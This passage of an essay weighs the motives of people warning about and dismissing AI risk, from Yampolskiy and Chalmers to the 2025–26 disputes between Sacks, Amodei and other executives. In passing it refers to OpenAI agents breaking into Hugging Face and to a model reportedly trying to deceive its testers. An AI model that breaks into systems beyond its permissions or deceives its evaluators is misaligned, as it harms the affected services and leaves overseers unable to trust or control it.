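People who warn about AI have made the same charge against their critics. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) listed dozens of objections to worrying about AI and some possible motives for them. He thought many researchers and executives had an obvious conflict of interest, because their careers, funding and stock options depended on nobody interfering with their work. He compared them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

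Yampolskiy also quoted Seth Baum, one of three people who surveyed the AGI conference in 2009. Baum suggested in 2018 that the prospect of a machine that outperforms humans could threaten people's sense of their own worth, so some would reject the idea even if it were true. He also distinguished scepticism aimed at understanding from scepticism that serves a political end.

The tobacco comparison doesn't fit the sceptics of 2010. Tobacco companies had good evidence that their product was killing people, whereas nobody had comparable evidence about AGI. Yampolskiy was also inconsistent about experts. He defined denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but when sceptics cited a majority of AI researchers, he replied that nobody gets to vote on the truth. He thought a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced, and Yudkowsky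 had similarly told XiXiDu to go away and read. But Hanson had read nearly all of that literature and debated its main author for weeks, and he remained unconvinced.

Yampolskiy also had an interest in the dispute, since he works on AI safety, a field that grows when people are worried. "This is not fear mongering", he wrote, adding that AI researchers didn't have enough fear. Readers who distrust a chip designer's reassurance because of his job have the same reason to distrust Yampolskiy's statement.

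Some of his other evidence is more useful. He reported that after a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malicious AI, senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it, worried about its effect on the field's funding. One objection on his list was that people should keep quiet because public discussion might bring regulation or another collapse in AI funding.

XiXiDu had asked why so few well-known people were raising the alarm. A commenter gave him a partial answer, citing the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought human-level AI somewhat more likely than not by 2100 and took the possible disasters seriously. Chalmers had said nothing in public until the organisers of the Singularity Summit invited him to speak in 2009. He described a stigma around the subject, which he traced to science fiction and to AI's early failures. The commenter said people in the field also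 feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

If speaking up carried a stigma, experts' silence was weaker evidence that they were unworried than it seemed. It was still some evidence, because most of the silent ones may have thought the idea was silly, and one philosopher can't show how many others were holding back. Supporters of the warnings could also use the stigma to explain away any amount of silence. Researchers' anonymous answers are a better test, and in AI Impacts' surveys many of them put a noticeable probability on disaster.

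### When the people warning also sell the machines

The older suspicions about hidden aims persist. Truthdig accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind their concern for safety. But in 2010 the Institute's supporters openly discussed their hopes of escaping death, and by 2025 Yudkowsky wanted AI research to stop, which is hard to reconcile with pursuing those hopes. Gleiberman calls effective altruism, which presents itself as evidence-based charity, an "ideological and interest-driven project" that reflects its major funders' financial interests. Those interests might well explain why money went to one research group and not another, but they can't explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

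In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about being afraid of the kind of system his company was building. Sacks also claimed that Anthropic was largely responsible for a rush of state laws that were damaging start-ups.

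About a week later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in a statement. He said start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it made no sense for Anthropic to harm them. He also defended its support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, and noted that Anthropic had backed an exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

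The exemption for small companies is a good answer to the specific charge, because a company that wants to crush small rivals with paperwork doesn't ask the government to excuse them from it. It doesn't settle the broader question of Anthropic's motives, because the company might gain in other ways, for instance by becoming the supplier that nervous customers trust. Sacks also had an interest in the dispute, as a technology investor defending an administration that wanted lighter rules.

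The argument resumed on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

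Altman and Musk run companies that compete with Anthropic, so their support makes it less likely that the proposal was a trick to help Anthropic alone. The proposal could still benefit all of them. If a few leading companies agree on how fast to develop AI, each can spend less on competing with the others, and newcomers may find it harder to catch up. Economists would be suspicious of such an agreement in any other industry, even if everyone who signed it was sincerely frightened.

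Far more money is at stake now than when the Institute operated on about $500,000 a year. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, about 130,000 times that amount. A motive too slight to matter in 2010 could now easily affect what a company says.

A company's motive for raising alarm is harder to judge. Alarm can bring regulation, frighten customers and depress the share price, which gives a company reasons to keep quiet. But it can also be a boast, because a machine that might escape human control must be very powerful, and investors want to own powerful machines. Szabo's joke about marketing, which did not fit the Institute, applies much better to a company that sells what it warns about.

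Outsiders also have to take more on trust than they did in 2010. Anyone could check the argument about the chess robot by thinking it through. But outsiders usually can't check a company's claim that its newest model tried to deceive its testers, or that it didn't, and the company's word is weaker evidence if it has a motive for making the claim. This applies equally to an executive who says that everything is under control. The difficulty of checking such claims is a strong argument for Amodei's first proposal, provided that the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish what they find. OpenAI only partly allowed this after the attack on Hugging Face.

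People can compare what companies say with what they do. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is respectable, since a careful company that stops may only hand the lead to a careless one. But Weizenbaum warned about this reasoning, and it benefits a company with $65 billion in revenue more than it benefited a charity that wasn't building anything.

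Individuals sometimes provide better evidence because they lose something by giving a warning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested. He may be wrong about the danger, but his warning wasn't meant to protect his shares.
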